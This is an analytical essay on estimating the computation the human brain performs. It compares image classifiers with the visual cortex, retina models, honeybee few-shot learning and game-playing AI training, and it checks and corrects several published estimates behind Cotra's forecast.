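Carlsmith starts from EfficientNet-B2, a classifier designed to use few FLOP, which gets about 95% right. People can recognise about ten images a second, although choosing an ImageNet label takes them much longer. A network that keeps up with them needs:

1e9 FLOP per image × 10 images per second = 1e10 FLOP/s

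He then estimates the share of the brain that does this work. A 1995 estimate gives V1 about 3e8 neurons, but more recent counts in chimpanzees suggest the number could be up to ten times higher. He found no good source for the whole visual cortex, so he assumed it has 1e9 to 1e10 neurons, or 1% to 10% of the brain's total. He guesses that naming objects uses at least 1% of V1, or about 0.3% of the visual cortex, and at most 10% of the visual cortex.

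The final number is an allowance for making the classifier as good as a person. A factor of 10 roughly covers the difference between the network's 150,000 input values and the million or so cells that carry signals out of the eye. A factor of 100 is the extra computation used by BiT-L, a network that copes better with unfamiliar photographs. The highest value, 1,000, adds another factor of ten for further improvements, which Carlsmith admits he made up. The estimate is then:

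brain FLOP/s = 1e10 × allowance / share of the brain

| Case | Share of visual cortex | Share of brain | Allowance | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1–1% | 10 | 1e13–1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01–0.1% | 100 | 1e15–1e16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 | 3e16–3e17 |

The results cover almost the same range as the mechanistic estimate, but this agreement means little because two guesses produce most of the spread. The results also depend on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates several objects in a picture, uses 3e11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Using it instead would raise every figure in the table by more than two orders of magnitude, unless locating objects also takes up a larger share of the cortex.

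Carlsmith argues that an estimate well above 1e17 FLOP/s would require assuming that EfficientNet-B2 performs less than about a thousandth of the computation needed to do what 1% of V1 does. He takes this as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is not much too low.

### How much of vision a classifier covers

The share of the brain is the hardest of these numbers to defend. Carlsmith compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that the question has an answer, so even a millionth may not be a safe minimum.

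Recordings from monkeys offer a rough way to estimate how much of V1's work an image network does. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in V1. The picture on the screen explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them, and in those it explained 28% on average. A network trained to classify images could predict about half of that explained variation. Multiplying these shares (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5) gives 7% of the variation in V1. If the network also did 7% of V1's work, Carlsmith's high case would fall to between about 5e15 and 5e16 FLOP/s. However, predicting some of a neuron's activity is different from doing some of its work.

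The rest of the activity includes many things a classifier doesn't do. In mice, V1 neurons also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze. Human V1 fills in the missing steps of an interrupted motion. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020), Storrs, a vision scientist, says that naming the main object in a picture is a tiny part of what the visual system does. She thinks it mainly represents a three-dimensional space full of objects, including what they are made of and what one could do with them. She suspects that the brain needs this representation before it can recognise objects. If she is right, the brain has to do much of this other work to name an object, and a classifier that skips the work is taking a shortcut.

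The shortcuts that networks use to classify pictures can fail when the pictures change. Carlsmith cites a test set called ObjectNet, built to remove the usual clues from backgrounds and viewing angles, on which classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on other tests. A later network recovered much of this loss, reaching 80% accuracy when allowed five guesses per picture. In another experiment, people and networks saw pictures for a fifth of a second. The networks were over five percentage points more accurate on ordinary pictures, but people generally did better on distorted ones. People can also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, as well as individual objects such as a particular mug.

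Another problem with using brain activity to measure a task's difficulty is that the brain is inefficient at some tasks. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, but a computer does it in one FLOP. Vision is a fairer test because animals that failed to spot food or predators died, so there was strong selection pressure for the brain to process images efficiently.

### Why estimates from the retina differ so much

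Scientists understand the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, better than almost any other neural circuit. Its output passes through about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated the retina as a detector of edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations:

1e6 cells × 100 calculations × 10 detections per second = 1e9 calculations per second

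Carlsmith compares this with two neural networks trained to predict when individual ganglion cells fire. One, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, modelled salamander cells. The other, by Batty and colleagues, modelled primate cells and captured about 80% of the explainable variation. To scale up from the retina to the brain, he multiplies by 1,000 to 1,000,000. The low end comes from comparing numbers of neurons and the high end from comparing numbers of synapses. Comparisons of mass, volume and energy use give figures in between.

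| Model of the retina | FLOP/s per ganglion cell | Whole retina | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1e3 | 1e9 | 1e12–1e15 |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | 1e7 | 1e13 | 1e16–1e19 |
| Batty and colleagues | 1e8 | 1e14 | 1e17–1e20 |

Most of the disagreement is about the retina's function. Moravec counted the computation needed to extract useful information from a scene, while the networks are trained to reproduce the timing of each cell's spikes. Batty's network updates about 1,200 times a second, compared with ten in Moravec's estimate, a factor of 120. Each update takes about 1e5 FLOP instead of 100, another factor of 1,000.

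Moravec left out some of what the retina does, including anticipating motion, adjusting to changes in light and suppressing vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. But Carlsmith would be surprised if these tasks needed 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as detecting edges and motion.

The network figures also depend on choices that have little to do with biology. Maheswaranathan's salamander network needs 2e10 FLOP/s to predict one cell but only 2.2e10 to predict 2,500, because nearly all the computation can be shared between cells. Carlsmith therefore divided the total by 2,500. He was less sure how Batty's primate network would scale, so he attributed all its computation to one cell. The primate estimate could be much lower if that computation can be shared too. It also hadn't been shown that networks this large were necessary. EfficientNet-B2 can name the objects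 in ten full-colour photographs a second with half the computation that the salamander network uses on a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels.

The efficiency multiplier depends on useful performance, so Moravec's approach is closer to measuring the right thing, even if his answer is too low. Either way, the retina may not represent the rest of the brain. It learns less, and its signals mostly travel in one direction, whereas the cortex has many loops. Moravec argued that evolution probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision is so important to survival, which would make his estimate for the brain too high.

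### CoAtNet-7 and area V1

Gunnar Zarncke made a simpler comparison in *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, an online post he described as playing with rough numbers. He matched all of V1, with 280 million neurons, to CoAtNet-7, a much larger classifier with 2.5 billion parameters. It uses 2.6e12 FLOP per image. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives:

86e9 / 280e6 = 307

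307 × 2.6e12 FLOP × 10 images per second = 8e15 FLOP/s

This matches the figure he printed. He made a similar calculation for training, by spreading the computation over 18 years of growing up. CoAtNet-7 took 2e23 FLOP to train, and 18 years is 5.7e8 seconds:

307 × 2e23 FLOP / 5.7e8 seconds = 1.1e17 FLOP/s

Zarncke reported 5e16, about half of what his inputs give. The total is 6e25 FLOP, and he noted that his results were lower than Cotra's. But scaling by neurons treats the brain as 307 separate networks, each trained on its own data. In Cotra's formula, a single network 307 times as large would also need about 100 times as many data points, which raises the total to 6e27 FLOP, close to her median of 1e28 for the lifetime hypothesis. The apparent disagreement therefore comes mostly from how Zarncke and Cotra scale up training.

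The estimate of the brain's running compute is also uncertain. V1 takes up about 1% of the brain's volume but only 0.3% of its neurons, so scaling by volume would give 2.6e15 FLOP/s. If V1 has ten times as many neurons as Zarncke assumed, the estimate falls to 8e14. V1 also does not recognise objects on its own. Zarncke left out the later visual areas to avoid counting abilities that the network lacks, but attributing all of the recognition to V1 raises the brain estimate.

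Zarncke ended up rejecting his starting assumption that an algorithm already did what this region does, and he considered not publishing the post. The eye has 120 million rods (its light sensors for dim conditions), while the network receives about a quarter of a million pixels. The visual system also assembles a stable picture from the blurred fragments it gets as the eyes move, builds something like a three-dimensional model, and follows actions over time, though later areas may do some of this. A network doing the full job would need more computation.

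Comparing his network with Carlsmith's reveals another weakness. Each man considered his network roughly as good as a person at classifying images, yet CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. Large networks can keep gaining a little accuracy by using much more computation, so "human level" on one test does not determine the amount of computation even to within three orders of magnitude.

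### A brain estimate or an efficiency multiplier

The same measurements can answer two different questions. If M is the network's FLOP/s and s is the share of the brain that does the same job, then:

brain FLOP/s = M / s

This assumes that the network and the brain are equally efficient. To find out whether they are, a researcher needs an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s from somewhere else, which we can call B:

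efficiency multiplier = M / (s × B)

Putting the first result into the second formula gives a multiplier of exactly 1 for any network and any brain. Zarncke's data cannot show both that the brain performs 8e15 FLOP/s and that CoAtNet-7 is as efficient as V1, because reaching the first conclusion requires assuming the second.

With Cotra's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s as B, the comparisons give these multipliers:

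| Network | FLOP/s at ten images a second | Region's FLOP/s if the brain performs 1e15 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2, against 1% of visual cortex | 1e10 | 1e11–1e12 | 0.01–0.1 |
| The same, with an allowance of 100 | 1e12 | 1e11–1e12 | 1–10 |
| CoAtNet-7, against all of V1 | 2.6e13 | 3.3e12 | 8 |

The figures in the last two rows are near Cotra's factor of 10 and below the penalty of 100 she assumed for equal performance. But the CoAtNet-7 figure ranges from 0.08 to 800, depending on which estimate in Carlsmith's range for the brain is used.

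Authors differ on which of the two readings they prefer. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, Eric Drexler compared several narrow AI systems with the neural tasks they resemble and concluded that the brain's basic capacity is below 1e15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith lists two of Drexler's cases. A speech recogniser ran on 1e9 FLOP/s, and Drexler matched it to at least 0.1% of the brain, which implies at most 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A translation system ran on 1e11 FLOP/s, and he matched it to 1%, which implies 1e13. Someone who trusts the figure of 1e15 could instead conclude that these systems were 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than the brain, or that they did much less than the brain regions in question, and the data alone cannot settle which conclusion is right.

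Cotra's forecast mostly avoids this circularity, because her brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s rests mainly on counting spikes and synapses. But suppose a forecaster based the brain estimate on image classifiers, then multiplied it by 10 to allow for machine learning's inefficiency. This would count the classifiers' wasted computation twice, because the estimate already includes it.

### How well current systems see

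These multipliers are meaningful only if the machine performs visual tasks as well as a person. Tests published in late 2026 show large gaps between the two on some tasks and none on others. Most of these tests use multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer each question and its close variants correctly on every try. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. The questions do not represent everyday vision, because each set of variants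 was developed from a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses harder pictures. It includes only questions that three people independently answered correctly, and leaves out those that models had already mastered. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, solving 65.6% of the questions within three tries. It solved 83.4% of those that involved telling similar things apart but only 27.5% of those that involved counting, and no other model did better at counting. Because of how the questions were chosen, these scores show where models fall short of people, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

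Models are still weak at the three-dimensional understanding that Storrs and Zarncke found missing from classifiers. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive puzzles meant to distinguish people from programs. Perception errors caused 57.1% of failures, and misjudging depth was the leading cause for every model. The models often misread even the results of their own actions. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Most of the difference arose because Gemini misread the scene more often.

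However, *FlowBench* (2026) found GPT-6 Astra more accurate than people on every category of spatial question about real scenes. The model scored 94.2% against 87.2% for people on which objects were closer or further left, and 85.6% against 71.3% on whether things lay within a given distance. People did better than all the base models on simulated scenes. The exact margins are uncertain because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions.

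Machine vision is therefore much broader than it was when Carlsmith wrote, but it also takes far more computation than EfficientNet-B2. Qwen3.8-27B, the language model whose energy use Luo and colleagues measured, performs 54 times as many FLOP on one token as EfficientNet-B2 does on an image, and answering a question takes many tokens. Much of this computation goes to language and reasoning rather than vision, but the increase still makes Carlsmith's highest allowance, a factor of 1,000, seem less excessive than it did in 2020.

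### Whether networks resemble the visual cortex

Carlsmith compared classifiers with the visual cortex partly because of their accuracy and partly because networks trained only to label pictures turned out to be the best available predictors of how visual neurons respond. This suggested that the networks and the cortex do some of the same processing. Researchers measure this similarity, called alignment, by showing the same images to a network and to an animal or person, then testing how well activity in one predicts activity in the other.

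Later work makes alignment look like weak evidence, especially in V1. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) found that an untrained network with random parameters matched macaque V1 better than any trained one, though training did improve the match with higher visual areas. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) found that simple hand-designed filters predicted V1 much better than learned models did. An untrained network cannot recognise anything, so predicting V1 well does not show that a classifier does V1's job. This counts against Zarncke's choice of region and the high case in Carlsmith's table.

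Models can also score high on similarity to the brain and still differ greatly from it. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. By one common measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did. But many very different models scored about the same, and even the best often failed to reproduce how each visual region relates to the others, a pattern that was very consistent across people.

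Making networks larger has not reliably made them more brain-like. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 models under controlled conditions and found that alignment with monkey neurons levelled off at about 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) likewise found no benefit from size when it compared models with human scalp recordings, although it had only a few matched pairs of models. By contrast, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that existing models that performed better on new images also resembled the human visual cortex more. Those models differ in training data and design as well as size, so Gokce and Schrimpf's controlled experiment is better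 evidence about the effect of size.

For the multiplier, behaviour matters more than neurons, and there Gokce and Schrimpf found steady improvement. They compared which objects models and primates confuse with one another, and fitted this curve:

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × (C / 1e13)^−0.06

C is the training compute in FLOP. The curve approaches a perfect match, but halving the remaining gap takes roughly 100,000 times as much training compute. Gokce and Schrimpf also estimated that the best way to improve overall alignment is to spend most of any extra compute on data, with the number of parameters growing only as C^0.3. Under that rule, 100,000 times as much compute would make the network only about 30 times larger. A classifier that errs as people do might therefore need a manageable amount of compute to run but an extremely large amount to train this way. Matching human errors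 is a stricter standard than the multiplier requires, because a machine can see as well as a human without making the same mistakes.

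## Honeybees compared with few-shot image classifiers

A honeybee's brain is small enough that an ordinary neural network can perform as much computation, which lets a forecaster compare a machine with a whole animal instead of a patch of cortex. Cotra made such comparisons informally, claiming that computer vision models match bees and that the models of 2020 fell between bees and mice.

She reasoned that such comparisons would have made a very large error in her estimates obvious. If a transformative model took ten orders of magnitude more computation to train than she thought, the models of 2020 should have been far less capable than a fruit fly, whose brain is about 100 times smaller than a bee's. If it took ten orders of magnitude less, they should have matched primates or large birds. Both conclusions assume she was right about how training computation grows with model size, so the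 check mainly tests her estimate of how large a transformative model has to be.

Eleni Shor, posting as guicost, tested the claim about bees in 2021 after working on it as an intern at Open Philanthropy. Shor looked for a task that scientists had given to both bees and machines, which avoids the problem Astral Codex Ten saw in the comparison with AlphaStar.

The task was few-shot image classification, sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few labelled examples. An n-way k-shot test has n categories and k examples of each. Shor chose the task mainly because results existed for both bees and machines, but also thought it relevant because a system that learns new tasks quickly could learn economically important ones. The pictures had to be unfamiliar enough that bees could not classify them by instinct, but natural enough that a bee's brain was not completely unsuited to them.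 Shor admitted that this balance was debatable.

### The bees in the maze

Shor took the bees' results from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee entered a maze with three chambers and saw a sample picture on the first wall. It flew through a small hole in that picture into the second chamber, where it could see four more pictures through a transparent wall, at the back of the third chamber. Each had a tube in the middle, but only the tube in the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube the bee landed on as its answer.

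The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. During training, each bee saw one picture of each kind and got a reward for choosing the one identical to the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits per bee, the researchers tested three things:

| Test | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Match a training picture to an identical one | 60% |
| Match a new picture to an identical one | 61–62% |
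| Match a training picture to a new one of the same kind | about 60% |

A bee choosing at random would be right 25% of the time. Zhang and colleagues kept moving the rewarded picture so that the bees could not memorise its position. In a control test where all the pictures were the same, the bees chose at random, so they were not finding the reward by smelling the sugar. The bees also did well when the choices were grey copies of coloured pictures. In a separate experiment, bees learned to tell apart two pictures of the same kind, so they were not grouping pictures simply because they couldn't see the difference.

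Shor was impressed that the bees could match by category at all, because they had practised only exact matches. Oddly, they did no better on exact matches, which should be much easier. Shor attributed this to their poor eyesight. A bee's eye has a resolution of roughly 100 by 100 pixels, and from the second chamber each picture would have filled only about 20 by 20 pixels.

Poor resolution may not explain all of the bees' errors on exact matches. A network comparing two identical pictures would almost never make a mistake, even at 20 by 20 pixels, as long as the other pictures looked different. Bees may also lose track of the sample, or sometimes want to do something else. If such lapses caused most of the errors on exact matches, they probably caused many of the errors on categories too, and 60% understates how well bees can classify.

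### The matching network

Shor compared the bees with an image classifier from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its features. A much simpler program then uses the labelled examples to draw boundaries between the categories. Training adjusts the network to produce features that make this second step work well on categories absent from the training data.

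The system scored 72.8% on CIFAR-FS, a set of small pictures (32 by 32 pixels) of things ranging from aeroplanes to cats. It had to choose among five categories after seeing one example of each, while the bees chose among only four. To convert the bees' score to a five-category test, Shor imagined a classifier made of separate yes-or-no detectors, one for each category, all with the same error rate. An error rate that gives a score of 60% with four categories gives about 55% with five.

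The network was therefore more accurate than the bees, even though Shor had picked the least accurate model on a public list where scores ranged from about 70% to 90%. Shor thought the bees' pictures were somewhat harder, because the two kinds of flower look very similar, and treated the performances as roughly comparable.

### A thousandfold difference

Shor estimated the bee's computation with Carlsmith's method for the human brain, using central values for the firing rate and the cost of each operation. The counts of neurons and synapses are those of a honeybee:

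synapses: 1e9 × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 3e9 FLOP/s

neurons: 1e6 × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e10 FLOP/s

The total is 1.3e10 FLOP/s. Visual learning takes place largely in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that hold about a third of the bee's neurons, so Shor counted a third of the total, or about 4e9 FLOP/s. Shor guessed that a choice took five seconds, which gives 2e10 FLOP per choice.

Lee and colleagues did not report how much computation their network used. Shor estimated it from ResNet-18, a similar network with 18 layers instead of 12, which uses about 5e8 FLOP on a picture of 112 by 112 pixels:

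5e8 × (12 / 18) × (32 / 112)² = 2.7e7 FLOP

Shor gives this as 2e7, a thousandth of the bee's figure. Applied directly to people, that ratio would mean a transformative model needs only 1e10 to 1e14 FLOP per subjective second, compared with Cotra's central estimate of 1e16. Shor had expected bees to be more efficient, and took the result as a reason to expect transformative AI somewhat sooner. A tentative adjustment of Cotra's forecast moved it about five years earlier. Shor also thought the result somewhat supported Cotra's method, because three orders of magnitude is not a large difference compared with the uncertainty about how much computation brains perform.

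### Recounting the network's computation

The estimate for the network is too low. Lee and colleagues list the size of every layer, so it is possible to count the operations directly. Their network has four blocks of three layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters, 3 by 3 pixels, over a grid, and the grid halves in width and height after each block. The number of multiplications, each followed by an addition, is:

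grid positions × 9 × inputs per position × filters

| Block | Grid | Filters per layer | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.8e8 |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 160 | 1.4e8 |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 320 | 1.5e8 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 640 | 1.5e8 |

These come to about 5e8 multiply-adds, or 1e9 FLOP. Shor's shortcut failed mainly because ResNet-18 shrinks a picture before its main layers process it and has fewer filters in most of those layers. With the corrected figure, the bee uses about 20 times as much computation as the network, rather than 1,000 times.

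However, this network was also better than the bees. Lee and colleagues' results include an older and much smaller network, with four layers of 64 filters, that scored 55.5% on the same test, almost exactly the bees' converted score. Counted the same way, it needs about 3e7 FLOP per picture, which is close to the figure Shor used. By this comparison, the bee needs about 700 times as much computation as the network.

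So Shor's ratio is roughly right for a network that matches the bees' score, but not for the network Shor chose. Raising accuracy from 55.5% to 72.8% took about 36 times as much computation. If the bees' pictures were harder than those in CIFAR-FS, or if lapses of attention lowered the bees' score, the larger network is the fairer comparison. Either network could probably be made smaller, because engineers can often remove many near-zero parameters with little loss of accuracy, as one of Shor's readers pointed out.

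### Doubts about the bee's side of the calculation

The five seconds is a guess. Tests lasted ten minutes, during which about ten bees made two visits each, so a visit took at most about 30 seconds on average. Shor reduced this to five seconds to allow for gaps between visits and time bees spent on other things in the maze. The estimate of the bee's computation is proportional to that figure, so using half a second instead would make the estimate ten times smaller.

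The network's figure also covers only one picture, whereas a bee had to look at the sample and then at up to four others. Running the network on all five would take five times as much computation and make the bee's apparent disadvantage five times smaller.

Shor had no neuroscience background and assumed that bee neurons fire as often, and take as much computation to model, as human ones. With the full ranges that Carlsmith gave for human neurons, a bee's choice could take from 3e8 to 2e12 FLOP. The lower figure is less than the larger network uses. The human values also might not fit bees. Small animals tend to perceive faster changes than large ones, so a bee's synapses may fire more often, which would raise the estimate.

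The computation needed to decide when each neuron fires matters more for bees than for people, because bees have fewer synapses per neuron. A bee has about 1,000 per neuron, while AI Impacts' figures for a person, 86 billion neurons and 1,000 trillion synapses, give more than 10,000. Deciding when neurons fire therefore makes up three quarters of Shor's estimate for the bee. If a bee's neurons are simpler to model than human ones, the total falls almost in proportion.

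### A single-purpose network and a many-purpose brain

Shor considered the bee's other abilities the largest source of bias in the comparison. The network only classifies pictures, while a bee's brain also controls flight, finds the way home and learns from smells. Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, mentions the best-known example, the dance a returning bee uses to tell its nestmates the distance and direction of food. One reader argued that if bees had needed only the skill Zhang tested, evolution would probably have given them far fewer neurons.

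Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who edited the Alignment Newsletter, proposed a correction. He gave three reasons to think the comparison favoured the network:

- Bees use their eyes for other jobs, such as detecting movement and judging depth.
- Bees can probably classify a wider range of pictures than the network can, including stylised ones.
- A bee might recognise the right picture 90% of the time but fly to it only 60% of the time.

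Another reader doubted the second point, recalling that bees were bad at abstract shapes. Shor answered that bees are fairly good at them, and in one experiment they told symmetrical symbols from asymmetrical ones with about 85% accuracy.

Shah guessed that correcting for these biases would change the result by a factor of about 50, so he estimated that a transformative model would need one-twentieth as much computation as a human brain, rather than one-thousandth. He called this a wild guess. It is based partly on the judgement that a model that transforms the economy would need a fairly broad understanding of the world, so it could not leave out as much of what a brain does as an image classifier can.

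Shah got his 20 by correcting Shor's original ratio, so it is unrelated to the 20 that comes from recounting the larger network. Applying his factor of 50 to the recount reverses the result for the larger network, which would then need 2.5 times as much computation as the brain. The smaller network would still need about one-fourteenth as much as the brain.

Another way to allow for the bee's other abilities is to count only the part of its brain that works on the task. Shor took Carlsmith's guess that people use between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex to classify images, and applied those shares to the bee's mushroom bodies. The table uses the same shares with the corrected counts, and its last two columns give the efficiency multiplier for each network.

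| Share of the mushroom bodies | Bee's FLOP per choice | Multiplier, small network | Multiplier, Lee and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2e10 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 2e9 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.3% | 6e7 | 0.5 | 17 |

Five of the six multipliers are below 1, and only the highest, 17, exceeds Cotra's factor of 10. This is modest evidence that her factor was too high for a narrow visual task. But the bee study is too imprecise to distinguish a multiplier of 1 from one of 10. The shares come from a guess about people, and the multipliers differ by a factor of more than 10,000 even before allowing for uncertainty about the bee's neurons or the five seconds.

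### Training and inborn knowledge

All these figures leave out the computation that went into training the network, and one reader thought that including it would bring the machine closer to the bee. Lee and colleagues describe 21 rounds of training for the 72.8% version, each with 1,000 practice tests of 55 pictures. A training step usually takes about three times as much computation as labelling a picture, so the total is about 3.6e15 FLOP. Shor's estimate for a whole bee brain implies that it performs this much in about three days. (If each round contained 1,000 batches of eight tests, which the description also allows, the equivalent is 25 days.)

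Shor was right to leave training out when testing Cotra's factor of 10, which concerns the computation a finished model uses. But Cotra's formula also depends on how much data a model needs, and the bees needed much less. Lee and colleagues trained the network on 48,000 labelled pictures (600 in each of 80 categories) and had it practise the same kind of test it would later take. The bees trained on four pictures and practised an easier task.

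The bees may also have learned a little during the tests, because they still got sugar for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues limited this by allowing each bee only about two visits at a time and returning to the original training in between.

The difference between four pictures and 48,000 exaggerates how much better bees learn, because the network starts with random parameters and a bee does not. Bees and their ancestors have long depended on flowers for food, so bees may be born with a visual system suited to telling plants apart. These bees had also lived in a hive with an exit to the outdoors, and could have seen many real flowers and landscapes before the experiment. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the categories were inborn or learned.

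Shor doubted that familiarity explained much. The pictures showed flowers from angles a foraging bee would rarely see, and the bees did no better on flowers than on the other categories. This is evidence against the bees using specific knowledge of flowers, but weaker evidence against their using general visual abilities, such as picking out edges and shapes. Those abilities would help equally with all four kinds of picture, and a network has to learn them from its training data.

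Shor suspected that a bee learning during its life is more like GPT-3 picking up a new task from a few examples in its prompt than like a network being trained. Evolution would then be the equivalent of training. On this view, the bee's 80 visits should be compared with the single example per category that the trained network needs, and the bee no longer looks more sample-efficient. Even this comparison would be unfair to the bee, because it had to work out what the maze was for. Once it had, it could match new pictures straight away.

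Which comparison is right matters for Cotra's forecast. If bees really learn from so little, there may be a much better learning method for researchers to find. But if most of their ability is inborn, developers have to supply the equivalent through training, and the few examples a bee needs are a poor guide to how much data that will take.

### How bees recognise patterns with few neurons

Shor's calculation treats the bee as seeing one small, still picture. Real bees move while they look, which can make the problem easier. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, filmed bees on a test that seems to require the concepts of "above" and "below". The bees had to choose a pattern in which any shape appeared above a reference shape, or below it. The bees turned this into a simple discrimination by flying in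 a regular way and inspecting the pattern one part at a time.

Work published in 2025 supports the idea that movement saves computation. *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* (MaBouDi, Richter and colleagues, 2025) examines how bumblebees scan patterns in flight. Technology Networks' *Bees Could Teach AI How to Better Recognize Patterns* describes a computer model of the bee brain from the University of Sheffield, in which a bee's movements shape the signals in its brain so that it can identify patterns easily. James Marshall, the senior author of the Sheffield work, concluded that robots could gather information by moving instead of relying on massive computing power.

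*Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence* (2017) simulated a simple circuit in which neurons in the mushroom bodies receive signals from simple feature detectors. The circuit was enough to reproduce some of the ways bees generalise from one pattern to another and recognise a pattern that has shifted in their field of view. The patterns included sets of bars at different angles, which are much simpler than photographs of landscapes.

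This research affects the estimate in two opposite ways. If a small circuit is enough for the task, the bee probably used most of the 4e9 FLOP/s that Shor attributed to it for something else. That would make the lower rows of the table more realistic and the network look less efficient. But a bee that scans a picture for several seconds gets more information than a network that receives it once, so the bee had an advantage that Shor did not count.

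The bees' movement also makes the figure of 20 by 20 pixels uncertain. Shor inferred from the transparent wall that the bees chose in the second chamber, but Zhang and colleagues recorded a choice only when a bee landed. A bee that flew halfway to a picture before deciding would have seen it at about 40 by 40 pixels, sharper than the pictures the network received. *Effects of object motion on visual acuity in honeybees* (2026), which tests very fine differences in size and movement, uses a maze designed to control for distance. The bees choose in a central chamber and then fly down one of two arms, each 1.3 metres long.

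Bees also did not evolve to classify photographs. In *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, Marshall and Barron (2024) consider a task much closer to what insects evolved to do, moving around without help, and favor the insects. They object that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, need enormous and costly computation to control a robot, take too long to train, and often have to run on a separate computer that controls the robot by radio. Marshall has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he also works for Opteran Technologies, which bases robot software on insect brains. The comparison is also unfair to the machine for much the same reason that Shor's is unfair to the bee, since a transformer trained on language can do a great deal that no insect can.

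## Game-playing systems compared with human players in training

The comparisons with the visual cortex and the honeybee mostly concern the computation a network uses after training. Games are better for comparing training, because developers have published how long their systems played and how much computation they used, and there are rough figures for how much professional players practise. Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its parameters to earn more of them. The system usually plays against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent.

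### How many lifetimes the systems played

According to Cotra, AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play and OpenAI Five on 200, counting 32 years as a lifetime. Both numbers differ from what the developers reported.

OpenAI (2019) put OpenAI Five's experience at about 45,000 years of Dota, or 1,400 lifetimes, seven times Cotra's figure. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give details that support the larger number. The system went through about 220,000 training iterations of 32 updates, and each update used 1 to 3 million time steps of 0.133 seconds:

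220,000 × 32 × (1e6 to 3e6) × 0.133 s = 9e11 to 3e12 s, or 30,000 to 90,000 years

Cotra's figure better fits Rerun, a version of OpenAI Five that OpenAI trained from scratch after the original beat the world champions. Rerun used the original's final design and about a fifth of its training computation. If it got as much play out of each FLOP as the original did, it trained on about 8,400 years of play, or 260 lifetimes.

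All these figures count each match once, although copies of the network control all five characters on a team. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reported that an earlier version played 180 years of games a day, or 900 if each of the five bots is counted separately. Counting each bot separately, OpenAI Five had about 7,000 lifetimes of experience.

For AlphaStar, Cotra's figure is too high. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of twelve agents that trained for 44 days, or 3.8 million seconds. Each agent learned from about 50,000 steps a second, and a step covered 0.37 seconds of play on average:

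50,000 × 3.8e6 × 0.37 s = 7e10 s, or 2,200 years

The agents trained on their recorded games twice, so each may have played only half as much. The team also reports that each agent had 16,000 games running at once, which would come to 1,900 years at normal speed, within the same range. One agent therefore had 35 to 70 lifetimes of play, and all twelve together had 420 to 840. Even 840 lifetimes is a twelfth of Cotra's figure. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives up to 200 years per agent, about six lifetimes, for an earlier version that beat a top professional 5–0.

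The corrections bring the estimates from the two games closer together. If we multiply lifetimes of play by Cotra's tenfold penalty on computation, AlphaStar suggests a factor of 4,000 to 8,000 for the lifetime hypothesis instead of 100,000, and OpenAI Five suggests 14,000 instead of 2,000. Both corrected factors are still above the 1,000 she chose.

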